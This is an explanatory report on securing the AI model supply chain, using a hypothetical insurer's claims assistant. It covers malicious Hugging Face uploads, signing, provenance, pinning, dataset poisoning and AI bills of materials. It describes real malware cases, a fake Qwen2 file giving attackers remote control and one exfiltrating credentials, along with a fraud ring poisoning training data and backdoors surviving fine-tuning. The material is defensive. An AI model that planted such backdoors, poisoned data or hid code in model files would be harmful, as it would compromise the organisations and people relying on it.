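Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 on that hub. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and many of the others were probably demonstrations or tests.

Of these 41 models, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelShield detected all of them because the 41 are, by definition, the models it found. To see what it had missed, the researchers ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked all 565 alarms by hand. They found 8 malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught 5. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, the true total would be about 66 rather than 41, but eight models are too few for a reliable estimate.

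The other 557 alarms were false. They affected only 5.6% of harmless models but made up 98.6% of all alarms, because harmless models are much more common than malicious ones.

False alarms would be a serious problem for Hugging Face, but they are a poor reason for a company like the insurer to do without a scanner. Ali and Case scanned about 2,500 Hugging Face models for each day of uploads, and at that error rate the hub's staff would have to look into about 140 false alarms every day. The insurer might download a dozen models a year. It could run all four scanners and expect about two false alarms every three years, each of which would take somebody an afternoon to look into.

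### Three incidents

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face and described it as a version of Qwen2, an open-weight language model. According to Ali and Case, its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a single command. Loading it connected the user's machine to the attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine. The file used an old packaging method that other researchers had already shown could get past scanners. It stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads before ModelShield flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report, and Amazon, whose cloud hosted the server, also took action.

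It isn't clear how many people this harmed, because Ali and Case don't know how many of those who downloaded the file also opened it. Another malicious model that they found within an hour of its upload already had 126 downloads, which suggests that automated programs account for many of these downloads.

The second piece of real malware from the spring scan posed as a small add-on produced by fine-tuning. When loaded, it ran commands to identify the machine and its user, read the list of accounts, collected the environment variables and sent all of this to outside servers. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and developers often keep passwords and cloud keys in them. An attacker who got the insurer's keys this way could later log in as a member of staff.

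In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI package, and people who installed it also got software that used their machines to mine cryptocurrency. These users had done little wrong, since they had requested a genuine package by its correct name.

The insurer could have avoided both malicious models by accepting only safetensors files, or by noticing that each was the size of a short document, which is far too small for a language model. Neither precaution would have helped with the library, because libraries are supposed to contain code. To guard against that kind of attack, the insurer needs to know who made a file, how they made it, and whether it has changed since somebody last checked it.

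### How a producer signs a model

In ordinary digital signing, a producer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. A program computes a hash of the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only the holder of the private key could have made the signature.

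A large model usually consists of many files, so OpenSSF's model-signing tool hashes each one, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest and signs it. If an attacker replaces any file, the new file's hash won't match the manifest and the check will fail.

Looking after the private key is the awkward part. Developers lose or leak keys, and a public key posted on a web page has the same weakness as a posted hash. Sigstore is a free signing service that OpenSSF hopes to extend from ordinary software to machine learning. It avoids long-lived keys as follows:

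1. The producer logs in with an account it already has, such as a company email address or the identity of its build system.
2. The producer's computer makes a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account for a few minutes.
3. The producer signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and the certificate in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

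To verify the model, the insurer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Its software then checks that the signature matches the certificate and that the log entry was made during the few minutes the certificate was valid. It must also check that the certificate names the account the insurer expects. People can easily forget to set up this last check, and without it the others offer almost no protection, because an attacker can open an email account and use it to put a valid signature on malware.

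The public log also helps the producer. If someone breaks into its account and signs a model, staff who check the log can find the entry.

None of this works if the producer doesn't sign its releases. The insurer can still sign its own copy of the base model after checking it. This signature won't prove where the file came from, but each machine that later loads the model can use it to confirm that it has the copy the insurer approved.

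### What build provenance adds

A signature alone doesn't show how the producer made the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording this. The system that builds a program issues an attestation that gives the program's hash, the build process, and the source code and other inputs. For a model, the inputs would include the training script, the datasets and the starting weights, each with its hash.

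SLSA has three levels for builds. At the first level, a record exists, but the producer's own staff may have written it and could have falsified it. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach, so a compromised job can't forge its own record.

Suppose an attacker gets into an employee's account at the company that makes the insurer's base model, alters the weights on a laptop, signs the result and uploads it. The signature is valid, but the attacker has no genuine provenance record because the training system never produced this file. If the insurer requires a provenance record from that system, it will reject the model.

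The protection fails if the thief can use the training system itself, which will record the malicious run like any other. An investigator could still learn from the record which dataset or script was different, and this would speed up the search for other affected models, but the record wouldn't have protected the first customers.

SLSA also suits models less well than ordinary software, because training is hard to reproduce and, for a large language model, far too expensive for a customer to repeat. The insurer therefore has to trust the record, and producers who regard their training data as a trade secret may leave out the part the insurer most wants to see.

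### Why a name isn't enough

Most scripts that download a model from a hub refer to it by name, and that name points to whatever version its owner uploaded most recently. If the maker uploads a new version, the insurer's next automatic build will use a model the insurer hasn't tested. Abandoned names are a worse problem. If a maker closes its account and the hub lets a stranger register the same name, every old script that uses the name will download the stranger's files, even though the stranger hasn't broken into anything.

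Pinning prevents this. The insurer records the hash of the exact version it checked, and its software loads only that version. The pin should cover the whole folder, because a change to the custom code or settings can do as much damage as a change to the weights. The insurer should also store its own copy, since a hash cannot restore a file that the maker has deleted. The joint guidance recommends a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved.

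Pinning works for packages too. A company that had pinned its AI library to an older, clean version in 2024 would not have installed the cryptocurrency miner through a routine update. But it would have gone without security fixes until someone approved a newer version. Approving updates is a small, regular job, and if nobody is assigned to it, the insurer will end up running software with well-known vulnerabilities. A pin also preserves whatever version the insurer started with, so anyone who pinned the fake Qwen2 on its first day would have got the same malware every time.

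### Data from outside

Suppose the insurer buys a table of typical repair prices to help the assistant spot inflated claims. The joint guidance advises putting such data on an isolated system first, testing it automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes.

The insurer can check the table for duplicates, missing regions and impossible values, and compare its prices with invoices the insurer has already paid. These tests will catch careless tampering and many honest mistakes, but probably not a 3% increase in windscreen prices in one city. Hashes and signatures don't help either, because they only reveal changes made after the seller published the table. The guidance makes the same point and says that methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation are still in development.

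### Whether the model behaves as claimed

Tools that check model files mostly do not examine the weights. Kellas and colleagues, for example, state that PickleBall is not meant to stop manipulated weights.

The insurer has to run the model to check its behaviour. It could repeat some of the maker's published tests and compare the scores, then try the model on several hundred old claims whose correct outcome it knows. A large gap between its results and the published scores could mean that the file is corrupt, that someone has altered it, or that the maker exaggerated. The guidance recommends such tests at the start and at intervals afterwards, and warns that they are useless if an attacker has also tampered with the reference data. The tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the old claims almost certainly don't contain its trigger.

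The guidance also suggests training several models on different data and investigating when one disagrees with the rest. That is too expensive for the insurer, which is using someone else's model because it can't afford to train its own. Another suggestion is to fine-tune or compress a model before use, which can damage malware hidden in the weights and reduce some kinds of poisoning. The insurer is going to fine-tune anyway, but it shouldn't rely on this for security, because backdoors survived fine-tuning in the work that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

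A valid signature shows who released a model, but not whether the model is harmless. The maker may have trained and signed it without knowing that the training text was poisoned. The insurer can still use the signature to identify whom to contact if the assistant starts approving strange claims.

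## What an AI bill of materials records

The insurer can learn from a signature who released its base model, but not which of its own systems contain that model or what else went into them. An AI bill of materials holds this information in a form that a program can search. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group defines it as a structured record of an AI system's components and the supply-chain relationships between them.

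The group calls this record an "SBOM for AI". Records with other names differ slightly in scope. CycloneDX is a bill-of-materials format that OWASP maintains. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, defines an ML-BOM as an inventory for a machine-learning model. The G7 version covers the whole system, so at the insurer it would also include the document store and the payment tool.

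### How it differs from similar documents

An ordinary SBOM lists software. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with agencies in 13 other countries, sets out 17 data fields, such as a component's name, version, producer, licence and hash. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, so one for the claims assistant could follow this guidance without mentioning the model's weights, which are in a safetensors file that contains no code.

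In a 2023 statement quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA also took the broader view that AI is software, so AI models and the data they depend on belong in SBOMs. On that view, an AI bill of materials is simply a properly completed SBOM. The 2026 guidance still applies its general fields to AI, but it adds no AI-specific fields and refers readers to the G7's list.

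A model card describes one model's intended uses, limitations, test results and biases to people who might use the model. On Hugging Face, it is mostly free text in a README file. The card for the insurer's base model might include a warning that the model is unreliable in Welsh, but it wouldn't list the packages on the insurer's machines, because its writer wouldn't know what the insurer has installed. A CycloneDX bill can include a model card in structured form.

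Many companies also keep a list of the AI tools their staff use. At the insurer, this might include the claims assistant, a translation service and a coding tool, with the manager responsible for each. The list helps the company find tools that nobody approved. But it has only a single line for the claims assistant, which doesn't record the model or data the assistant contains.

An attestation, such as a SLSA build record, is a signed statement about one artifact. A bill may contain some of the same facts, but a data scientist may have typed them in weeks after the training run, with nothing linking them to that run.

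According to CISA, the author's signature on a bill assures recipients that they have the bill as its author created it, but its accuracy and completeness need separate checks. If a data scientist forgets to list a dataset, the signature on the incomplete bill will still be valid.

Bills also have few places to record test evidence. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared the fields of its proposed framework for such evidence one by one with those of SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, versions of the two main formats. Neither format had an explicit field for evidence such as a model loader's security rules or the results of probing a running model. The insurer could therefore record that it has an input filter without attaching evidence that the filter works.

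### The G7's minimum elements

The G7 group published its list of minimum elements on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The list built on the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's June 2025 concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. It is voluntary and creates no standard or legal requirement. Its elements add to the general SBOM elements, so the insurer would still list its ordinary packages as usual. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change as AI develops, according to its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

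There are 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the bill, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The path from an incoming claim to a payment |
| Models | 13 | The hash of the fine-tuned weights |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Where the past claims came from |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The library that runs the model |
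| Security properties | 4 | The filter on incoming documents |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | A score for resistance to manipulation |

The *metadata* cluster describes the bill itself. It lists the bill's author separately from the component's producer. If the base model came without a bill, the insurer may have to write one, and readers should know that the model's maker didn't write it. The cluster also records the "generation context", the stage at which the bill was created, because a bill from before fine-tuning describes a different model from the one that handles claims.

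The metadata also include the relationships between components. One component may include another or largely derive from it. CISA's general guidance defines a dependency more narrowly, as a component that another needs to operate. The claims assistant runs without its training data, so under CISA's definition the bill's author might not record the connection.

*System level properties* cover how the parts work together. The data-flow element records where information goes, including any outside services the system calls. For the claims assistant, it would show that text from a claimant can reach a model with access to payments. The data-usage element can record whether the system's data are also used to improve the model. Here it would show that decisions from one quarter are used as training examples in the next. Both facts would be useful to anyone looking for ways to attack the assistant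 by prompt injection or data poisoning, and to the staff who have to prevent such attacks.

In the *models* cluster, the hash lets the insurer match the bill to the file it runs. If the bill's author can't access the file, perhaps because another company hosts the model, they should mark the hash as unknown. The model's description should include its lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The G7 group also allows several producers for one model, such as one company that did the original training and another that fine-tuned it. CISA's general guidance specifies a single producer for each component, which suits a software package better than a model that two companies trained in turn.

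For each *dataset*, the bill should give an identifier, a hash, the sensitivity of the data and their origin, including how people collected, cleaned and labelled them. It should also record when one dataset largely derives from another. But the G7 group provides no element for each dataset's share of the training data. The bill would list the same datasets before and after OpenSSF's 70/30 attack.

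*Infrastructure* covers the software needed to run the system, including the tools it uses, and a link to a separate bill for the hardware. The other two clusters are less like a list of components. *Security properties* include controls such as input filters, any security certifications, and a link to known vulnerabilities. *Key performance indicators* include robustness scores and operating figures such as uptime. A busy team may well leave uptime blank, because it changes constantly and doesn't help find a poisoned dataset.

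None of the 50 elements mentions the system prompt by name, although a change to it could affect every decision the assistant drafts. The group discussed an element for autonomy, meaning how much a system can decide or do by itself. It agreed that autonomy matters for security and that recording it could help people assess the damage from a compromised system, but it left out a separate element because jurisdictions may handle the subject differently, including through safety requirements. As a result, a bill for the claims assistant could include all 50 elements and list the payment tool without showing whether a clerk must approve each payment.

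The group also says that a bill is not enough by itself to secure the supply chain. An organisation has to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. If a serious flaw is found in the library that runs the insurer's model, the bill will help only if a person or program checks it against the advisories.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list does not specify a file format for this information. CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used formats and advises organisations to accept any format that is widely used and works with other tools.

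OWASP released CycloneDX in 2018 to help people find vulnerabilities in software components, and added fields for AI in version 1.5 in June 2023 (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026, *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*). In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model", with its own name, version and identifier. The component should also have a model card, which has fields for the model's task, architecture, datasets, test scores and limitations. A "pedigree" section lists the models it derives from and any known models that derive from it.

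For a model on a public hub, the identifier can include the hash of the exact version, which the insurer needs to pin that version. However, an example in CycloneDX's own guide, for a fine-tuned Llama model, gives the name of Meta's original model but not its version. An insurer that copied this example would know which base model it had used but not which version, so it couldn't tell whether a problem later found in one version affected it.

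Another example in the guide classifies a Qwen model's weight files as datasets, so a search for datasets in that bill would also return the weights. The guide says that the model-card fields follow an older toolkit from Google's TensorFlow project, one of the few available at the time, and that CycloneDX plans significant improvements.

The Linux Foundation's SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) began in 2011, mainly as a way to describe software packages and their licences. Version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, introduced separate groups of fields called profiles. The specification has nine, including one for AI and one for datasets, and only the Core profile is mandatory. The AI profile covers how a model works, how it was trained and what its limitations are. The Dataset profile covers where data came from, how it was prepared and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

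The working group that designed these two profiles considered 103 candidate fields. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), members of the group, say that it chose 36, but they also say that 20 are in the AI profile and 18 in the Dataset profile, which makes 38. They don't explain the difference, but they may have counted two fields in both profiles. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which compares SPDX with Hugging Face model cards, shows that the AI profile takes five required fields from other profiles, including the download location and the release date. The Dataset profile may use some of the same fields.

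The other three are the supplier, the version and the purpose. Rajbahadur and colleagues also count five required AI fields, presumably the same ones. SPDX's *AI*, the specification's page on the profile, requires every AI package to have two licence entries, one for the declared licence and one for the licence that the bill's author concludes is correct. None of the five fields concerns training data, so an author can apparently satisfy the AI profile without naming any training datasets. SPDX does have an optional field for autonomy, which the G7 group left out of its list.

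According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for vulnerability management and automated pipelines. Both can describe the claims assistant's model and its training data, so the insurer should probably choose whichever its existing security tools can read. If it chooses SPDX, it may have to do more by hand. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) write in *AIGen* that practical tools for generating AI bills in SPDX 3.0 remain scarce, though they present their own to fill that gap.

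### A bill for the claims assistant

Suppose each quarterly retraining starts from the previous quarter's model. A short bill for the version that the insurer deployed in July might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bill author | The insurer's machine-learning team |
| Date and stage | 6 July 2026, after training |
| System | Claims assistant, version 3.2 |
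| Model | July model, hash 9c41…07e2 |
| Derived from | April model, hash 51fa…c3d8 |
| Training data | Reviewed claims, April–June, hash 2b90…61aa; basic-check claims, April–June, hash e77d…0f14 |
| Origin and sensitivity of the data | Claimants' letters and staff decisions; includes injuries and addresses |
| Software | Model-loading library, version 4.1 |
| Document store | Policy documents as of 1 July 2026 |
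| Connected tools | Payment tool, limit £200 per claim |

A real bill would be much longer, mostly because even a small AI application can depend on dozens of software packages, each with its own name, version, licence and hash.

This bill omits the base model from the public hub because the July model derives from the April model, whose own bill names the base model. CISA accepts either one large document or several linked ones, as long as the recipient can access all of them. Linked bills save the insurer from copying the base model's details every quarter, but if one is lost, the others no longer connect the current model to the base model.

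### Which models descend from a poisoned dataset?

In September, an investigator discovers that a fraud ring planted forged claims in the basic-check claims from January to March. The insurer needs to know which of the models it is using descend from that dataset. Its bills contain the following information:

| Item | Made from | In use in September |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen claims (a dataset) | Basic-check claims, January–March | For training only |
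| April model | Base model; reviewed and basic-check claims, January–March | No, replaced in July |
| July model | April model; reviewed and basic-check claims, April–June | Yes, in the claims assistant |
| Phone model | Base model; windscreen claims | Yes, on the claims phone line |
| Letter model | Base model; letters from the legal department | Yes, for routine letters |

If staff search only for models trained on the poisoned dataset, they will find just the April model, which is no longer in use, and might conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

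The search has to follow every link. It starts with a list containing only the poisoned dataset, and each pass adds anything made directly from an item on the list. The first pass adds the windscreen claims and the April model. The second adds the phone model, which learned from the windscreen claims, and the July model, which started from the April model's weights. The third finds nothing new, so the search stops. Of the models on the list, only the July model and the phone model are in use, and neither was trained directly on the poisoned dataset.

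A model descended from a poisoned dataset doesn't necessarily behave badly. The windscreen claims might include none of the forged ones, and later training might have weakened the forged claims' effect on the July model. The insurer still has to test both models, perhaps starting with claims from the repair shops in the forged files. But it can leave the letter model running, and the search takes a computer less than a second.

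This works only if every bill refers to a dataset in the same way. CycloneDX lets authors describe a dataset inside a model's card or list it as a separate component that the card refers to. The guide suggests the first method for private or filtered data, which would include everything the insurer trains on. But two data scientists might then describe the same claims data differently, and a program might not recognise that both descriptions refer to one dataset. For its own records, the insurer should list each dataset separately, with a hash.

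An online example from CycloneDX lists the training data of a text-to-speech model as a separate component, but gives the data's version only as "SNAPSHOT" and includes no hash. If somebody poisoned that dataset between two training runs, someone searching such bills couldn't tell which model was trained on the poisoned version.

The search is also limited to the available bills. If the poisoned data were a collection of web pages, the insurer would need to know what the base model was trained on, which its maker may keep secret. CISA asks bill authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. Either way, the insurer can't rule out a problem. A program that treats a missing entry as a "no" would wrongly clear all of the insurer's models, since they all descend from the base model.

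### How the SPDX group checked its fields

Rajbahadur and colleagues checked the SPDX fields in four ways, one of which was to compare them with laws and ethical standards. They found fields for 13 of the 14 kinds of information they took from the EU's AI Act, but none for the parties involved in testing.

They also interviewed ten practitioners between 2022 and mid-2023, before the release of SPDX 3.0. The interviewers asked what people would want to know about an AI system, without showing them the proposed fields. SPDX 3.0 can represent everything the participants suggested except configuration and deployment, which the working group had postponed because they were difficult to capture. The insurer would miss configuration in particular, since that includes the split between its two sources of claims.

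The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical. One of them, an engineer at a startup, said their team usually gave documentation a low priority and then suffered for it. A team like that could leave most of the fields empty even if the set of fields were perfect.

For the third check, the researchers used six use cases from a team that CISA had convened, including vulnerability management and the risks of third-party AI. They combined these into three themes, extracted 46 requirements from eight related studies and found SPDX fields for all 46. This is limited evidence because one of the researchers extracted the requirements and the lead author, who had also led one of the eight studies, checked the results. The researchers then presented their work at two meetings, with twelve and four participants. The participants were broadly positive but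 said they would need more time to go through the work line by line.

In the fourth check, between June and September 2024, a team at a large multinational software company found that the SPDX fields could supply everything on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from other companies, programs that collected information from websites and hubs could fill in 40% of the fields in a bill. Staff would have to find the rest by hand or leave it blank. The manual search might be acceptable for the insurer, which has one base model to look up, but would be a lot of work for a company with hundreds.

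All four checks mainly tested whether SPDX has a suitable field for each piece of information. They didn't measure whether the entries in real bills are correct, or whether a company with bills finds a poisoned dataset faster than one without them. Good bills probably do speed up the search, but this study provides no evidence either way.

The researchers themselves say that SPDX 3.0 is adequate for traditional AI but urgently needs new fields for software built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as the insurer's base model. They want it to cover prompts, agents, guardrails and the sources an answer relies on, most of which the claims assistant has. In version 3.0, the insurer can record its system prompt in a general comment field, but few programs would check that field for it. A draft of version 3.1 came out in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet,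 2026) describes it as a candidate for testing, with 76 types of relationship between components instead of 59.

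## How complete and how trustworthy AI bills of materials are

The insurer could trace its poisoned claims because every bill in that example was complete and correct. Real bills are often incomplete or wrong. The field for a model's training data, for example, may be blank or contain a description too vague to be useful, such as "text from various sources". It may also name the wrong dataset, because whoever filled it in was careless or had something to hide.

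A blank field does the least harm, since a program can mark the model as unknown and leave it for a person to check. A vague entry is worse, because a program searching for a poisoned dataset will find the field filled with something else and may clear the model. A false entry has the same effect on the program and will probably mislead the person as well.

### What 97,940 bills contain

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted blank and vague entries in AI bills of materials. They started with 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They generated a bill for each with OWASP's AIBOM Generator, a free tool that collects what it can find in a model's repository and arranges it as a CycloneDX file.

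The tool also scores each bill out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories, each with a maximum number of points, and calculates:

Points for a category = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × maximum points

Final score = total points × penalty factor

Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields take off another 5%. Before penalties, the average bill comes out like this:

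| Category | Maximum points | Mean share of fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.0 |

The mean final score was 54.31, about 95% of 57.0. This suggests that most bills of materials lost 5% for missing important fields and that few lost anything for missing critical ones.

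Much of the score of 54 is automatic. The four required fields are the name of the file format, the format's version, the bill's serial number and the bill's own version number. These describe the file rather than the model, so every bill gets full marks for them. Without these 20 points, the average bill earns 37 of the remaining 80, or 46%.

Other points are nearly as easy to get. Almost every bill includes the model's name, web page and download location, which the tool can work out from the model's address on the hub. Scores in the collection ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. A bill with the lowest observed coverage in every category and the 5% penalty would score 46.6 ((20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5) × 0.95), so in practice the scale starts at about 47.

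The model-card category contains the information the insurer most needs, but it has the lowest coverage. Only 38,542 bills (39%) name any datasets, 17% list technical limitations, and 10% include a safety-risk assessment. Seven other fields in this category, including intended use, ethical considerations and information about training, are blank in all 97,940 bills.

That last result looks more like a fault in the tool than an omission by the publishers, since it's hard to believe that none of them stated an intended use in the model card. The tool probably fails to find the text or to put it in the right field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, so the 19.51% reflects both the publishers' habits and the tool's limits.

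Publishers' habits matter, though, because the same tool gets very different results from different repositories. Of the bills that list both a dataset and a research paper, 49% also list technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that list neither. An insurer choosing between two similar models could use this as a rough guide, since a publisher who names the training data has probably documented other things too.

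The model description field is filled in 99.99% of the bills, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.2%) contain anything beyond placeholder text. The tool may again be the cause. hsiangjenli, in *[note] Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools*, describes how an earlier version inserted fallback values when it found no data, to keep the file's structure intact. This account comes from one user's notes, but it would explain the placeholders.

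The figures cover only the 3% of Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The rest are probably no better documented, though companies' private registries could be quite different.

### Why a high score doesn't make a bill true

OWASP presents the score as a measure of how well a publisher has documented a model. The score depends on whether fields are filled in, so a publisher who invents a dataset gets a higher score than one who leaves the field blank. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 bills by hand, but only to confirm that their program had copied the scores correctly. They didn't check the entries against the models or estimate how many are false.

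Zhang and colleagues' survey of bills of materials treats completeness and accuracy as separate measurements. For ordinary software, accuracy is sometimes easy to test. The tool JBomAudit compares the dependencies listed in an SBOM with the compiled Java program, which contains evidence of the components used to build it. Some entries for a model allow a similar check. The insurer can recompute the hash of the weights, count them and read the model's architecture from its settings file. But the weights don't contain a list of the training data, so the insurer can't confirm the training data entry, which it would need to trace a poisoned dataset.

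Generating bills of materials automatically doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which SBOM generators often gave different results for the same software, so at least some of those bills must have been wrong or incomplete. The paper's own system reproduced bills and results with 98.7% fidelity, but this was in a simulated environment, and a reproduced bill can still contain mistakes.

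Bills also go out of date. TechTarget's *Why CISOs should automate SBOM management with AI* points out that this happens as soon as a developer merges an update, and that a stale bill gives false confidence. If the insurer writes its bill in July and updates its model-loading library in August without revising the bill, a search for a flaw in the new version will miss the claims assistant.

### A bill made while the model trains

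Tools like OWASP's create the bill after training, from whatever the publisher uploaded. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, object that such a tool can't detect a substituted file or an unreported processing step because it doesn't monitor training. They built a platform that trains the model and writes the bill in the same job.

An engineer uploads the data, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform runs one of its own approved training programs in an isolated container and records the software environment. After training, it hashes the inputs and outputs, lists them in a signed attestation, and writes and signs a CycloneDX bill that refers to the attestation. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the bill and compare a file with its recorded hash.

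The insurer would have evidence that a model from this platform was produced by a job using these particular files and settings, so the engineer couldn't have trained on one dataset and declared another. But the insurer would have to trust the platform's operator, its software and its single signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. They also say that poisoned data in a valid format would go undetected, because the platform doesn't assess the data's quality or the intent behind it.

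Making the bill of materials took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That is about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. However, the researchers varied the number of passes through the data in this test and ran the jobs on one small machine. Hashing a large language model and its training data would take much longer, although the training would too.

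The larger drawback is that engineers can't run their own code, because code that controls the training process could falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression tasks on tables and images in TensorFlow, so the insurer couldn't use it to fine-tune the claims assistant. It also doesn't automatically link the bills of successive models, so after the fraud ring's forgeries were discovered, someone would have had to connect the July model to the April one separately.

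### Signed links between datasets, code and weights

TAIBOM, the proposal by Safronov and colleagues for signing and linking a system's parts, is designed to preserve those connections. It groups training datasets into packs, links each pack and the training code to the resulting weights, and links those weights to the code that runs the model. It also links the code to known software vulnerabilities. If researchers find a flaw in a training library, the insurer could follow the links to every model its staff trained with it.

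A valid chain shows that the files haven't changed since their owners signed them and that the signers vouched for the links. It doesn't independently show that training happened as they say. If a data scientist signs the reviewed claims but trains on different data, all the signatures will still be valid. Safronov and colleagues list the dataset providers, the signing authorities and the signing system among the things users must trust.

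Safronov and colleagues are less careful about poisoning. They include it among TAIBOM's uses, but the fraud ring's forgeries would already have been in the file when the insurer signed it. TAIBOM also has no settled way to withdraw trust from everything built on a dataset that is later found to be poisoned. The researchers leave this to future work, although the insurer would need the chain most during a recall.

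They give no measurements of overhead. For very large datasets, they suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the data, which would save time but weaken the protection considerably. If the signer samples 1% of a dataset's blocks at random and an attacker later alters ten blocks, the chance that none of the ten is in the sample is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An attacker who knows which blocks are in the sample can avoid them.

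### Hardware that records each step

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reduces the need to trust whoever runs the training machines by running each step of the pipeline inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed area that OpenSSF recommends for testing important models. Software there hashes every file that enters or leaves the step, records the settings and operations, and signs this record with a key that the hardware generates.

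The record for each step contains the hash of the record before it, so the records form a chain from data preparation to deployment. Atlas stores them in a public log that extends Sigstore's. A verifier first checks the signatures and hashes, then whether the expected software ran on the expected kind of machine, and finally as much of the model's history as the verifier's policy requires.

This gives stronger evidence than a signature from the insurer's own staff. A dishonest cloud provider couldn't skip a training step or swap a file without leaving a mismatch. An Atlas record would also cover settings, so comparing two runs would reveal the change from a 50/50 to a 70/30 mix of claims, provided the policy specified the approved split. A verifier can check the chain without access to the data, which may matter to producers with confidential data.

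The insurer would still have to trust the hardware's maker, the log's operator and the verifier. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. They also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. Vandendriessche and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because researchers have repeatedly found side-channel flaws in Intel's sealed environments. Atlas comes from Intel's research division and its prototype relies on one of these environments, so an independent evaluation would be welcome.

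In preliminary tests on two fairly small language models, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%. Checking time grew in proportion to the model's size, although storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The increase in training time may not be the same for large models, because developers train those on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues say attestation is still difficult to support on such chips. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor, but covering the whole computation will require newer hardware.

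### Who fills in the bills and who reads them

Even a well-made AI bill of materials does little good unless someone uses it. In its June 2026 memo, the Institute for Security and Technology accepts that AI bills do not by themselves "significantly improve customer supply chain security". They help customers understand a new risk and respond to it quickly. The concession is notable because Allan Friedman, who wrote the memo with Nick Leiserson, led the US government's work on SBOMs and wants AI bills to become compulsory.

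Someone at the insurer has to receive the warning about a poisoned dataset, search the bills of materials and have the authority to switch off a model. Many companies may not have such a person. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey on bills of materials in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with even ordinary SBOMs.

Vendors have reasons to leave fields blank. A detailed list of training data could help a competitor or give a copyright holder grounds to sue. The Institute's memo says that many of the largest vendors treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets. So the fields on data origin will often be blank for the most widely used models, where a poisoned dataset would affect the most customers.

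Customers have little reason to build tools for reading AI bills of materials that are mostly blank, and without readers, vendors have little reason to fill them in.

### A hosted model the buyer can't inspect

Suppose the insurer replaces its open-weight model with a hosted one, which runs on the vendor's machines and answers requests over the internet. The insurer still has to write a bill for the claims assistant, but it now knows much less:

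| Entry | With the open-weight model | With the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Checked against the downloaded file | The vendor's label |
| Hash of the weights | Computed by the insurer | Unknown |
| Original training data | Whatever the maker has published | Withheld |
| Software that runs the model | The insurer's own list | Unknown |
| Document store and payment tool | The insurer's own records | The insurer's own records |

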